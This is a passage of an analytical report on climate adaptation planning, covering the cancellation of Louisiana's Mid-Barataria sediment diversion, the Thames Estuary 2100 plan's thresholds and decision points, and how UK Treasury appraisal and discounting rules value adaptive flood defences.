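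The common figure of about 20 square miles is the Corps' projection for 2070. Tesfaye's *Coastal wetlands restoration project halted in Louisiana* (2025) gives around 30 square miles over fifty years, which is probably the 2050 peak of 27 square miles rounded up. The Maritime Executive's *BP's Deepwater Horizon Payout Funds $3B Coastal Restoration Project* (2023) gives the peak figure but dates it to 2070. The largest figure, up to 30,000 acres, comes from Floodlight's *Louisiana could be out billions of dollars if controversial coastal restoration stalls*. It is more than twice the Corps' projection for 2070 and matches none of the figures in the summary.

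The gain shrinks after 2050 because the new land also sinks as the sea rises. Even with the diversion, the basin as a whole would keep losing land. The third row subtracts about 3,000 acres that the birdfoot delta at the river's mouth would lose because the diversion would reduce its sediment supply.

The last row comes from models that a contractor, FTN Associates, used to design the intake and channel. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (2025) sent the results to the Corps in March 2025 with a comparison of the methods. Water flows through a diversion only because the river stands higher than the basin. FTN's modellers let that difference shrink as the sea rose and new land blocked the outlet, whereas the Corps' figures came from a model in which a given river flow always pushed the same amount of water through. In FTN's models, land formed faster and then disappeared faster,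 and much more dredging was needed.

### From groundbreaking to cancellation

Restoring land with river sediment had been central to the state's plans for years. Restore the Mississippi River Delta calls the diversion a cornerstone of every coastal master plan (*Restore the Mississippi Delta Responds to Suspended Permit for Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*, 2025). CPRA applied for a federal permit in 2016, and the project was cancelled nine years later.

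| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | The councils of Plaquemines and St. Bernard parishes vote against the project |
| December 2022 | The Corps issues the permit |
| 2023 | Trustees of the Deepwater Horizon settlement approve $2.26 billion |
| August 2023 | Construction begins |
| Late 2023 | Plaquemines Parish sues, and construction halts |
| January 2024 | Jeff Landry becomes governor; oyster companies and a marine mammal group sue in federal court |
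| April 4, 2025 | Landry orders a 90-day pause |
| April 25, 2025 | The Corps suspends the permit |
| July 17, 2025 | The state and the trustees terminate the project |
| October 2025 | The state cancels a second large diversion, Mid-Breton |

Landry appointed a new executive director and board chairman for CPRA in February 2024. Floodlight reports that later that year the federal trustees demanded a "clear statement" that the state remained committed to the diversion, and warned that the state might otherwise have to repay the $2.26 billion. The state did not resume the project. The trustees agreed to end it in 2025 and cut its budget to $618.52 million, the amount already paid out, according to NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project*.

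CPRA blamed costs, permitting concerns and litigation for the cancellation, but the state had helped create the permit problem. The Waterways Journal's *Permit Suspended for Mid-Barataria Diversion* reports that the Corps' district commander, in his letter suspending the permit, based the decision first on "the state's actions" and its public positions, and then on new information and possibly changed circumstances. CPRA's new chairman, Gordon Dove, had supplied much of that information in March, when he sent the Corps FTN's report and complained that the previous administration had started construction without local permits.

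According to ENR's *Louisiana Pulls Plug on $3B Sediment Diversion Project*, the Corps also accused the previous administration of withholding essential information. But Dove wrote in his letter that CPRA staff had apparently discussed the differences between the models informally with a senior Corps official. He also wrote that nobody had put FTN's report into the formal record or, to his knowledge, shown it to the public. The report dates from June 2022, six months before the Corps issued the permit.

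Mid-Breton never received a permit. The federal Permitting Dashboard records a delay caused by a contractor's poor work and another when CPRA moved a boat route to avoid an archaeological site. Citing Fox News, LSU Law's *Louisiana cancels Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion Project* attributes the cancellation to cost and the threat to fisheries. Baurick (2026), in *Louisiana’s accidental blueprint for restoring its coast*, puts the cost at $1.8 billion.

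### The smaller replacement

CPRA turned to an older project at Myrtle Grove, which Congress had authorised in 2007. ENR describes a diversion of 2,500 to 15,000 cfs, at most a fifth of Mid-Barataria's capacity, and a 12-mile pipeline for dredged sediment. CPRA would share the stated cost of $278.3 million with the Corps.

Dove expects the Myrtle Grove project to "deliver similar benefits", but CPRA's announcement gives no figures to support this. ENR reports that the project would build up to 200 acres a year and maintain about 33,880 acres of marsh over fifty years. The 33,880 acres are not comparable to Mid-Barataria's 13,400, because maintaining existing marsh is different from adding land. At 200 acres every year, Myrtle Grove would build 10,000 acres in fifty years, before any losses to sinking land and rising seas.

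In July 2025 the schedule called for permits by mid-2026, construction from late 2026 and opening in 2029. In April 2026, *Implementation Update* (Hare, 2026) listed a single diversion among CPRA's 106 active projects. Baurick reported that by November 2026 the state planned to spend $340 million on five smaller diversions. Even if the state builds all of them, it has given up the large flows that its earlier plans relied on.

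### Testing the case for the diversion

Supporters argued that the state needed a lasting source of sediment. Alisha Renfro of the National Wildlife Federation told Tesfaye that no other method would bring sediment into the basin regularly. Dredging crews can build a marsh quickly, but it starts to sink once they leave. The Corps' projections support this argument. In 2050, when the gain in acres peaks, the basin would have about 9 percent more land than without the diversion. By 2070 the gain in acres would be smaller, but the basin would have 26 percent more land than without the diversion, because so much of its other land would be gone.

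The new land would also weaken storms before they reached the city, lowering the surge at the levees on New Orleans' west bank by up to 1 foot in a storm with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Over Fifty Louisiana Civic and Business Leaders Urge State to Proceed* (2025) also expresses concern about whether people in southeast Louisiana will still be able to insure their property.

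The Davis Pond diversion, which the Corps built in the Barataria Basin in 2002 to hold back salt water, has unexpectedly created land, Baurick reports. A boat guide told him that one channel had gone from three feet deep to three inches. Sceptics doubted that diversions would build land at all. LSU Law calls it unlikely, even in the long run, because the river carries limited sediment, deltas naturally grow and decay, and the sea is rising. Davis Pond shows that this is too strong for the Barataria Basin, but not how much land a larger diversion would build or how long that land would last. FTN's results give the sceptics some support on those points.

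Kim Reyher of the Coalition to Restore Coastal Louisiana insists in *'He really turned the tide'* (Brook 2025) that only the politics had changed, not the science. She is mostly right about the timing, since FTN's lower estimates were three years old, but the public had been debating the project using the higher ones.

### Testing the case against it

Landry's objection to the cost has a solid basis. Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Cancels Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion* gives an estimate of about $1.5 billion in 2016, and the estimate had risen to nearly $3 billion by the groundbreaking in 2023. Most of the increase therefore came before Landry took office, and the previous administration went ahead knowing about it. Landry also claimed that dredging would cost taxpayers over $50 million a year. The Waterways Journal describes the state's concern as a cost of up to $50 million a year in the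 project's later years, so Landry presented the most it might cost in those years as the least it would cost in any year. Still, paying $50 million a year for even twenty years would add $1 billion.

The fishermen were right to expect heavy losses. The Corps found that fresh water and sediment would do major, permanent harm to the basin's oysters and brown shrimp, although red drum, menhaden and some other fish would benefit. Mitch Jurisich, an oysterman who was suing over the project, told Tesfaye that the oysters would be "totally gone". The Corps did not go quite that far, because growers might still use areas near the barrier islands. It also expected local shrimp and oysters to become scarcer without the diversion, but only decades later, when many of today's fishermen may have retired.

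The project budgeted roughly $400 million to reduce or compensate for local harm, but many opponents considered that too little. In WWNO's *Environmentalists lament, while oystermen celebrate, demise of Mid-Barataria diversion*, one oyster harvester said he wanted future planners to involve everyone, including people like him.

Plaquemines Parish sued over flooding and the price of flood insurance. The Corps' projections also support this complaint. Communities outside the levees, up to about 10 miles north and 20 miles south of the outlet, would flood more often at high tide. Near Myrtle Grove, storm surge could be as much as 1.7 feet higher by 2070. The project would protect part of greater New Orleans while exposing some fishing communities to more water. The total acreage of land built does not show this difference.

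The Corps' suspension letter cites an even worse forecast for the bay's bottlenose dolphins, an overall decline of 97 percent compared with no project. The environmental statement had already warned that only a remnant might survive near the barrier islands. Since the Corps had disclosed these expected harms before it granted the permit in 2022, they alone cannot explain why it suspended the permit in 2025.

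Two of the governor's other warnings are weaker. He said the diversion would worsen low oxygen in the waters around Grand Isle, but the Corps expected only minor to moderate changes in the basin's oxygen and nutrients. He also said it would affect drinking water in four parishes. Salt water moves up the Mississippi when the river is low, but the diversion would take no more than 5,000 cfs at those times. Dove's complaint was fair, though, if engineers had not studied this effect before construction, as he claimed.

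### What the planning analysis had tested

None of the environmental conditions that differed between the master plan's two 2023 scenarios was a stated reason for the cancellation.

| Uncertainty | Treatment in the 2023 planning method | Part in the cancellation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea level, subsidence and storms | Varied between scenarios | Not a stated reason |
| Cost growth | Planned separate check | Stated reason |
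| Errors in the land forecast | Planned separate check | Part of the state's case to the Corps |
| Losses to fisheries | Optional minimum for habitat | Main complaint of the oystermen |
| Permits and lawsuits | Not a scenario variable | Stated reason |
| A hostile governor | Not a scenario variable | Started the pause and ended the state's support |

The Corps studied the local losses in depth only after the master plan had selected the diversion. It compared six large designs, with maximum flows of 50,000, 75,000 or 150,000 cfs. None was as small as Myrtle Grove, so officials never saw how much land they would give up by choosing a design that did less harm to the fisheries.

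Checking costs and land forecasts separately could also hide their combined effect. The Corps' forecast of 13,400 acres works out at about 8.9 acres per million dollars at the 2016 price, and 4.6 at $2.9 billion. If FTN's range is also right, the figure falls to between 1.6 and 2.8, roughly 70 to 80 percent below the first. The drop could be smaller on the measure used in CPRA's planning tool, which averages land over fifty years, because FTN expected land to form sooner. Whether the diversion would still have made the list depends on how much the costs of competing projects rose.

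### Could a better analysis have saved it?

The cancellation may mean that the planners tested the wrong things. The opposition was predictable, since both parish councils had voted against the diversion two years before construction began. If the planners had included delays, higher costs and local losses in their analysis, they might have favoured several smaller diversions, or a large one that the state could open in stages. CPRA might also have negotiated with the oystermen before it settled on a design.

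The opposite reading is that no analysis could have bound Landry. The master plan included the diversion but did not oblige a later governor to build it, and a new governor could change CPRA's position by appointing a new board chairman. The legislature passed CPRA's annual plan unanimously in May 2024 (Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, 2025), but a vote for the whole programme did not commit anyone to finishing one project. The threat of having to repay $2.26 billion did not prevent the cancellation either.

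The second reading better explains why the project ended when it did. Landry objected to the harm to fishing communities as well as the price, saying the diversion would "break" Louisiana's culture of shrimp and oyster harvesting. A cheaper design with the same flow would not have resolved that objection. Jurisich, who fought the project, and Reyher, who supported it, both attribute the cancellation to the change in politics.

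But the previous administration had made Landry's task easier. It could have published FTN's report in 2022 and explained why the estimates differed. It could also have settled whether it needed local floodplain permits before construction, which Dove was still asking the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2025) in January 2025. These steps would have required no new simulations and would have removed two of the arguments the state later used against its own permit.

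Analysts could have planned for the cancellation without predicting an election. In robust decision making, they can assume that the state never builds its largest diversion, then see how much land the rest of the plan saves and which other projects become worth adding. They would also have to test the loss of both large diversions together, since Mid-Barataria and Mid-Breton faced the same governor and similar objections from fishermen. With five smaller diversions, a lawsuit or a missing permit might stop only one, but a governor who opposed diversions in general could still cancel all five.

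## Thames Estuary 2100: thresholds, lead times and decision points

The Environment Agency has so far avoided a fight like the one over Mid-Barataria, partly because it has not yet had to choose its most expensive structure. Its plan defers the decision on the Thames Barrier's future until 2040. Until then, the agency repairs and raises other defences, measures how the estuary is changing, and tries to keep every option for the barrier open. Its planners set decision dates by estimating when the water will reach the level at which each defence stops being adequate, then counting back the years needed to replace it.

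### From a water level to a date

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explained the method while the Environment Agency was still preparing the plan. The planners began by listing what drives flood risk on the Thames, including climate change, ageing walls and new building on the floodplain. For each driver they picked an indicator that somebody can measure, such as mean sea level or the number of times the barrier closes in a year. They then set a threshold for each indicator, the value at which someone must act to keep the risk acceptable, and listed possible responses. Finally, they estimated each response's lead time, the years needed to plan and build it. This gives a date:

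decision point = year in which the indicator reaches the threshold − lead time

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood wall is high enough until the sea has risen another 30 centimetres, and that a higher wall takes 15 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it reaches the threshold in 50 years, so the decision point is year 35. At 10 millimetres a year, it reaches the threshold in 30 years, so the decision point is year 15. Ramsbottom and Reeder's method uses the earlier date if the faster rise is within the band of uncertainty. The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely the faster rise is, but someone still has to judge which rates are too extreme to plan for. After each review, the planners repeat the calculation with new measurements.

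The Environment Agency fixes the heights of the defences in advance but may bring the deadlines forward if sea-level projections change. People who disagree about the climate can therefore agree on how high a wall must be and argue only about when to build it. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives these deadlines, where "downstream" means east of the barrier, towards the sea.

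| Deadline | Step | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2040 | Raise some downstream defences by 30–60 cm | Storm tides |
| 2040 | Choose an option for the Thames Barrier | Years needed for design and construction |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm | Regular high tides |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream defences by another 100–150 cm | Storm tides |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm | Regular high tides |
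| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates working | Still higher upstream walls would change the riverside too much |

### Working out the barrier's date

The Thames Barrier can become inadequate in two ways, one of which is a storm tide higher than it can hold back. The Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop giving the required protection in 2070. The agency's lead time is 30 years, so the decision point is 2040.

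The other limit is how often the barrier can close. Operators close it when they expect water to spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides will require closures more often. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the gates may become less reliable. Closures also obstruct ships and harm water quality. Ramsbottom and Reeder used a limit of 70 closures a year. Brand and Haigh, who worked with agency staff to build a tool for estimating future closures, use an average of no more than 50 a year.

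Higher walls upstream would let the operators leave the gates open on more high tides, so the agency wants the walls raised by 2050. The barrier can last until 2070 only if the private owners and other third parties who maintain most of the upstream defences raise theirs first.

Operators can also reduce closures by using the barrier for fewer purposes. Engineers designed it to keep out the sea, but the Environment Agency now also closes it when heavy rain swells the river, so that the incoming tide does not hold back the floodwater. Carbon Brief (2014) counted 43 closures in the 2013–14 season up to February 18, 38 for river floods and 5 for tides. The agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that if it keeps closing the barrier this often, the barrier will not be reliable enough for its original purpose. The agency therefore plans to stop closing it for smaller river floods.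 That would extend the barrier's life with little effect on most of London, but parts of west London would face a higher risk of flooding unless the agency and local communities find other protection.

### Four options for the barrier

The plan has four basic options for the end of the century.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the barrier | Upgrade the present structure to hold back higher storm tides | It must keep an ageing structure reliable |
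| Add flood storage | Let four areas of marsh fill during a storm tide, which lowers its peak, and upgrade the barrier later | It needs more reliable flood forecasts |
| Build a new barrier | Put a single set of gates farther downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach | It needs scarce riverside land |
| Build a barrier with locks | Use two sets of gates to keep out many ordinary high tides, with locks for ships | It costs the most and does more harm to the environment |

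The agency now counts seven options because it lists the possible sites for the last two separately, including conversion of the existing barrier. With locks, operators could close the gates as often as they liked without stopping all river traffic, and a second set of gates would provide a backup. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) adds that upstream walls would not need raising, and that walls between the old and new sites might come down.

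Under its current projections of sea-level rise, the agency cannot justify the extra cost of locks, but it expects London to need them by 2120 whichever option it picks in 2040. An upgrade or a single-gate barrier would therefore delay the largest structure by about half a century.

In 2012 the agency favoured two options, an improved barrier and a new one at Long Reach. Its later economic review found that the options had become much more similar in costs and benefits, so it kept all of them open. Four of the seven now have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Economic analysis alone is therefore unlikely to settle the choice, which may depend on effects on wildlife, shipping or particular towns.

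Some steps make sense under most of the options, such as maintaining the existing walls, raising the downstream ones and monitoring the estuary. Keeping the options open also requires land. Until it chooses, the agency needs rights to the sites for all of them, and it wants the barrier land ready by 2050. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend, and will narrow them down. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so each year of waiting keeps some of it from other uses. (How the Treasury's rules value that flexibility is a separate subject.)

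### The extreme case and the four claimed innovations

A plan that can change course still fails if the sea rises faster than any of its options can handle. The planners therefore included a severe case, called H++, in which extreme water levels rise by up to 2.7 metres by 2100. They used it to check that London would still have a workable next step if the sea rose that far, but did not propose building for it straight away.

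Ramsbottom and Reeder describe three thresholds for the height of storm tides. The present system of defences reaches its limit at the first, and the Thames Barrier, as normally operated, reaches its limit at the second. Operators could then turn the gates beyond their usual closed position to hold back more water, or the agency could add flood storage. These measures are no longer enough at the third threshold, and the remaining responses include a new barrier and, at the extreme, a barrage that shuts out the tide permanently.

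By comparison, the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise in sea level of up to 1.15 metres by 2100. The 2.7 metres also includes possible changes in storm surges, but the gap still shows how far beyond the usual projections the planners looked. They still had to set an upper limit, and they did not test for a sea that rose faster than H++.

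Ranger, Reeder and Lowe (2013), in *Addressing 'deep' uncertainty over long-term climate in major infrastructure projects*, credit the project with four innovations:

- It started from the decision and its constraints, and asked for climate science that bore on them.
- It combined models with expert judgement to build sea-level scenarios, including the extreme one.
- It laid out adaptation pathways, with measures in sequence and points for switching between them.
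- It set up monitoring tied to defined decision points.

Reeder worked for the Environment Agency and Lowe for the Met Office, and both institutions took part in the project, so this is partly an insider's assessment. The first innovation resembles the starting point of robust decision making. The last two go further than Louisiana's method, because CPRA does not say in advance which measurement would make a project necessary.

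### What the reviews changed

The environment department, Defra, approved the plan in 2012, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the agency's first review of the estuary. Approval gave the plan neither a statutory footing in land-use planning nor a long-term source of money. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* records that the plan's advisory group later wrote to the environment secretary to ask for both, and for a government review of how to maintain and fund defences that belong to third parties.

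The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, and people and property on the floodplain. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Most defences were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The review also concluded that the agency needed to better understand how to manage the barrier's closures.

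The agency used those findings in its 2023 update.

| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choice of barrier option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency* attributes the earlier date for the upstream walls to rising seas. The barrier decision moved earlier because the agency allowed ten more years for planning and approval before construction, although the date at which the barrier becomes inadequate is still 2070. The agency also found that it had underestimated the planning needed for the downstream walls. With a lead time of 10 to 15 years and a deadline of 2040, that planning has to start between 2025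 and 2030, or earlier if the lead time does not include construction.

Lead time can be as hard to estimate as sea level because it depends on consultations, permits, landowners and ministers. Planning and building the present barrier and its associated defences took about 30 years after the 1953 flood, which should have suggested a long lead time.

In the review, the agency also corrected its estimate of how much habitat between high and low tide would be lost by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598. That should mean it has to create less replacement habitat.

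### What the agency has built and spent

Most of the work so far has been repair. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes more than £450 million of work by the agency, the engineering firm Jacobs and the builder Balfour Beatty. The programme began in 2015 with inspections of the whole system and ended in March 2025. By the agency's own count, the programme improved protection for more than 34,000 homes, exceeded its original target for flood protection and saved £110 million.

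At Deptford in southeast London, the team planned repairs to cracked brickwork in historic river walls. At the Thames Barrier, it replaced worn tracks in the mechanism that latches the gates. Another project renewed the sloping sea defence on the southern shore of Canvey Island in Essex. The Environment Agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded* (2026) lists that project as complete, with 6,432 properties better protected.

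These projects are useful whether the sea rises slowly or fast, so the agency is unlikely to regret them. They are small compared with the later work. The agency expects to need £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50 percent more than it estimated in 2012. The increase is due partly to inflation and partly to the faster deterioration of the defences.

The upstream walls will be the first large test. A review for the mayor of London found that only 9 of the 126 kilometres of defences west of the barrier were high enough to last beyond 2050, according to Today in the Markets. The other 117 would need raising in less than 25 years. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some in the agency doubt this is feasible, because the work would involve so many landowners.

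### The barrier decision in 2026

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the officials blamed heavier-than-expected use of the gates. Building a replacement could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. The agency's published guidance, last revised in December 2025, still gives 2070 as the date.

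The method shows how much this matters. The table subtracts the 2012 and 2023 lead times from each possible date.

| Barrier option needed by | Decide by, with 20 years' lead time | Decide by, with 30 years' lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

With a 30-year lead time, the decision on a barrier needed by 2060 is due in 2030, four years from now, and the decision on one needed by 2050 was due in 2020. A 2050 deadline for reserving the land would also be too late for a barrier that had to be working by then.

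The closure figures support the officials' warning only in part. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* gives 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. Rosanes puts the total since 1982 at more than 221, which leaves about 33 since 2020, or roughly five a year. He also reports 50 closures in the 2013–14 season, so the rest of the 2010s had only 24. The agency expects 50 closures a year by 2035, ten times the recent rate. Such a steep increase is possible because a small rise in average sea level can push many ordinary high tides over the limit, but it is still a forecast. Past closures alone do not show that the barrier is wearing out early, and engineers' inspections would be better evidence.

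Ivan Haigh, one of the researchers behind the closure tool, gives a similar range of dates in *Before the flood*. If the agency keeps closing the barrier for river floods, he expects the barrier's life to end by 2030 or 2035. If the agency stops, improves its forecasts and raises London's walls, he is "fairly confident" that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060. Even 2060 is at least ten years before the date in the published plan.

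The estimated cost of a replacement has also risen, from between £6 billion and £9 billion in earlier public estimates to £20 billion, which is more than the agency's published total for the whole estuary. If that total includes a barrier at the earlier price, the new figure would raise it to between £27 billion and £30 billion. The increase could also break the near-tie between the options in favour of improving the existing barrier, unless the cost of improving it has risen as much or the structure is too worn to upgrade. Caroline Douglass, the agency's head of flood and coastal risk, told the *Financial Times* that the agency was "actively assessing options" for upgrading or replacing the barrier, but she did not announce a choice.

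### What the plan has proved so far

The monitoring has worked in one important respect. It showed officials that some of their assumptions were wrong, and they brought two major deadlines forward even though this made their task harder. The Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) on August 6, 2026, so the reviews have continued on schedule.

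The repairs are weaker evidence for the method, because any competent flood agency would fix cracked walls and worn gates even without adaptation pathways. To credit the method, one would need to show that it changed what the agency did, such as by leading it to reserve land at Gravesend that it would otherwise have let a developer build on.

No one has tested the hardest part either, which is making an expensive and largely irreversible choice when a threshold approaches. Moving a date in a plan is easy compared with finding £20 billion or persuading hundreds of owners to raise their walls. The agency had intended to reassess its options by 2030 and choose among them by 2040. If the barrier has to be replaced by 2060 and the work takes 30 years, the agency will have to do both by 2030.

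## How UK Treasury appraisal rules made room for an adaptive plan

Whichever option the Environment Agency chooses for the Thames Barrier, it will have to justify the cost under the Green Book, the UK government's guidance on judging proposals that use public money. Government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the guidance whenever a proposal involves significant spending, according to HM Treasury's web page *The Green Book* (2013, last updated October 2026). Officials estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option, then advise ministers on which offers the best value for money.

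An adaptive plan is hard to fit into this kind of appraisal because some of the spending is for the ability to take later action that may never be needed. The Treasury has accepted since 2009 that this ability has a value officials can estimate, but few English flood schemes had used such estimates by the time the Environment Agency reviewed the matter.

### What a central forecast misses

*Practical Appraisal Techniques for Valuing Adaptive Capacity* (Brisley, Wylde and colleagues, 2014) explains that analysts need a best estimate of each option's costs and benefits under the Green Book. In an ordinary appraisal, each option is a fixed project, and the best estimate comes from a central forecast. An invented example shows how this can go wrong.

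Suppose a town needs a sea defence and has three options. A large defence will cope with any likely rise in the sea. A small one is good enough if the sea rises slowly, but the town will have to replace it if the sea rises fast. The third is the small defence on wider foundations, so the town could raise it later instead of replacing it. All three give the same protection as long as the town does any later work on time. Costs are in millions of pounds, discounting halves any later cost, and p is the probability that the sea rises fast.

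| Design | Cost now | Later cost if the sea rises fast | Total, slow rise | Total, fast rise | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Small | 100 | 150 | 100 | 175 | 100 + 75p |
| Small, wide foundations | 110 | 40 | 110 | 130 | 110 + 20p |

Two analysts might consider only what to build today, and not what the town could decide later. The first, whose central forecast is a slow rise, compares costs of £100 million, £110 million and £150 million and recommends the small defence, because the extra £10 million for wide foundations looks like waste. The second is more cautious, plans for a fast rise and recommends the large defence. Brisley and colleagues call this second approach precautionary and describe it as the traditional one in English flood management.

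Once the calculation includes the later decision, the wide foundations have a lower expected cost than the small defence if 110 + 20p is less than 100 + 75p, which means p is above 10/55, or about 0.18. They always cost less than the large defence, because their total would be only £130 million even if a fast rise were certain. If p is 0.4, a slow rise is still the central forecast, but the expected cost is £130 million for the small defence and £118 million for the wide foundations.

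Economists call the wide foundations a real option. The town pays £10 million now so that it can raise the wall cheaply later if it chooses to. In a fast rise, the option saves £110 million on the later work, or £55 million after discounting. Its expected value, before subtracting the £10 million, is therefore £55 million times p, the probability of a fast rise.

Adding the third design also makes the disagreement easier to settle. If the only options are the large and small defences, the choice depends on whether p is above or below two-thirds, so someone who puts p at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent would choose different defences. Both would choose the wide foundations if the third design were available.

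### How discounting helps and hurts

Analysts use discounting to convert future costs and benefits into present values. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the version issued in February, they multiplied a cost or benefit in year t by 1/1.035^t for the first 30 years. The Treasury built up the rate of 3.5 percent from four assumptions:

rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

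Here δ is society's impatience, L is an allowance for catastrophes, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ is how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Nobody can be sure of these numbers far ahead, so the Treasury lowered the rate to 3.0 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. The 2003 edition of the Green Book had the same three rates, so the Thames planners did most of their work under them. *Incorporating real options into flood risk management decision making* (Woodward, Gouldby and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the 2003 rates.

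Critics complained to HM Treasury that these rates unfairly weakened the case for schemes with distant benefits. The Treasury commissioned a review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which recommended 3.0 percent for the first 30 years and 2.5 percent for the next 45. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

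The table applies several sets of rates to a benefit of £1 billion that arrives in 75 years.

| Rates for years 0–30 and 31–75 | Present value |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5%, then 3.0% (Treasury, 2003 to October 2026) | £94 million |
| 3.0%, then 2.57% (Treasury's sensitivity test, without impatience) | £131 million |
| 3.0%, then 2.5% (the review's standard recommendation) | £136 million |
| 1.5%, then 1.0% (the review's recommendation for "social insurance") | £409 million |

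Freeman and Groom would reserve the lowest discount rates for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic. The Environment Agency would have to persuade the Treasury that a barrier protecting London from the sea meets this test. That could be hard because storm surges are no more likely in a recession, although a flood in London could itself cause a national slump.

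Discounting shrinks distant costs as well as distant benefits, so its effect on an adaptive plan is mixed. It favours putting off expensive structures, as the Thames plan does, but makes it harder to justify spending today to keep a distant choice open. In the town's case, halving the later costs corresponds to raising the wall in about 20 years at a 3.5 percent discount rate. If the work would come later than that, p has to be higher to justify the wide foundations.

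| Years until the town would raise the wall | Break-even p, previous Treasury rates | Break-even p, review's standard rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 75 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

If the £110 million saving comes 75 years from now, it is worth only £10.4 million today at the previous rates, barely more than the foundations cost. The same discounting applies to the barrier with locks that the Environment Agency expects London to need by 2120. Under Green Book rates, the agency has a strong reason to delay building it but only a weak reason to pay now for features that would make it cheaper to build.

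### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed value for the probability p, so critics can fairly ask what an option value means. This difficulty is built into the appraisal framework, because Freeman and Groom define present value in terms of expected net benefits, and an expectation requires probabilities. Woodward and colleagues note that the UK's 2009 climate projections gave no likelihoods for the different emissions scenarios. They averaged their own results as if the scenarios were equally likely, a convenient assumption with no evidence behind it.

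The usual reply is to work out the break-even probability and ask only whether each person's estimate is above or below it. One engineer may put the probability of a fast rise at 0.25 and another at 0.9, and both can support the wide foundations because both estimates are above 0.18. If their estimates are on opposite sides of 0.18, the stakes are at least small. Choosing the wide foundations wastes an expected £4.5 million for someone who believes the probability is 0.1, and choosing the small defence wastes an expected £6.5 million for someone who believes it is 0.3.

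Minimax regret, which doesn't use probabilities, also selects the wide foundations. Their largest regret is £10 million, compared with £45 million for the small defence and £50 million for the large one.

I would not rest the whole case on break-even reasoning, though.

The answer depends on the engineers' estimates as well as the climate. The break-even would move from 0.18 to 0.29 if raising the wall cost £80 million instead of £40 million, or to 0.36 if the foundations cost £20 million extra instead of £10 million. Sea level could also follow more than two paths, so no single number separates the people who should buy the option from those who shouldn't, and a very fast rise might overwhelm even the raised wall. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the fast rise early enough to act.

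### Which came first, the rules or the plan?

*Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal* (Brisley, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) lists the policies that made room for adaptive flood defences. (FCERM stands for flood and coastal erosion risk management.) The table sets those policies beside the history of the Thames plan.

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | The Treasury publishes the edition of the Green Book in force when the Thames planners did most of their work |
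| 2005 | Defra supports long-term adaptability in its policy *Making space for water* |
| 2008 | Ramsbottom and Reeder describe the Thames method of thresholds and lead times |
| 2009 | The Treasury and Defra issue a Green Book supplement on climate change |
| 2010 | The Environment Agency issues new appraisal guidance and advice on adapting to climate change |
| 2012 | Defra approves the Thames plan |

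The Treasury and Defra defined a real option in their 2009 supplement as "an alternative or choice that becomes available through an investment opportunity or action". According to Woodward and colleagues, the supplement proposed real options as a suitable way to assess adaptation to climate change. The Environment Agency told analysts in its 2010 guidance to check how options perform in several possible futures, but Brisley and colleagues found in 2014 that this guidance left out the latest research on robust decisions.

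The Thames planners had their method before the Treasury and Defra endorsed real options for climate adaptation, so the method did not come from the appraisal rules. But the rules did permit the plan by the time ministers approved it.

The plan may have helped to change the rules, but this is harder to establish. The dates are consistent with it, and Defra was involved in both the plan and the supplement, so ideas could easily have passed from one to the other. But Defra had favoured adaptability since 2005, and finance researchers had worked out the theory of real options by the 1990s, so the supplement could have appeared without the Thames plan. Drafts of the supplement, or the recollections of the officials who wrote it, would be better evidence than the order of events.

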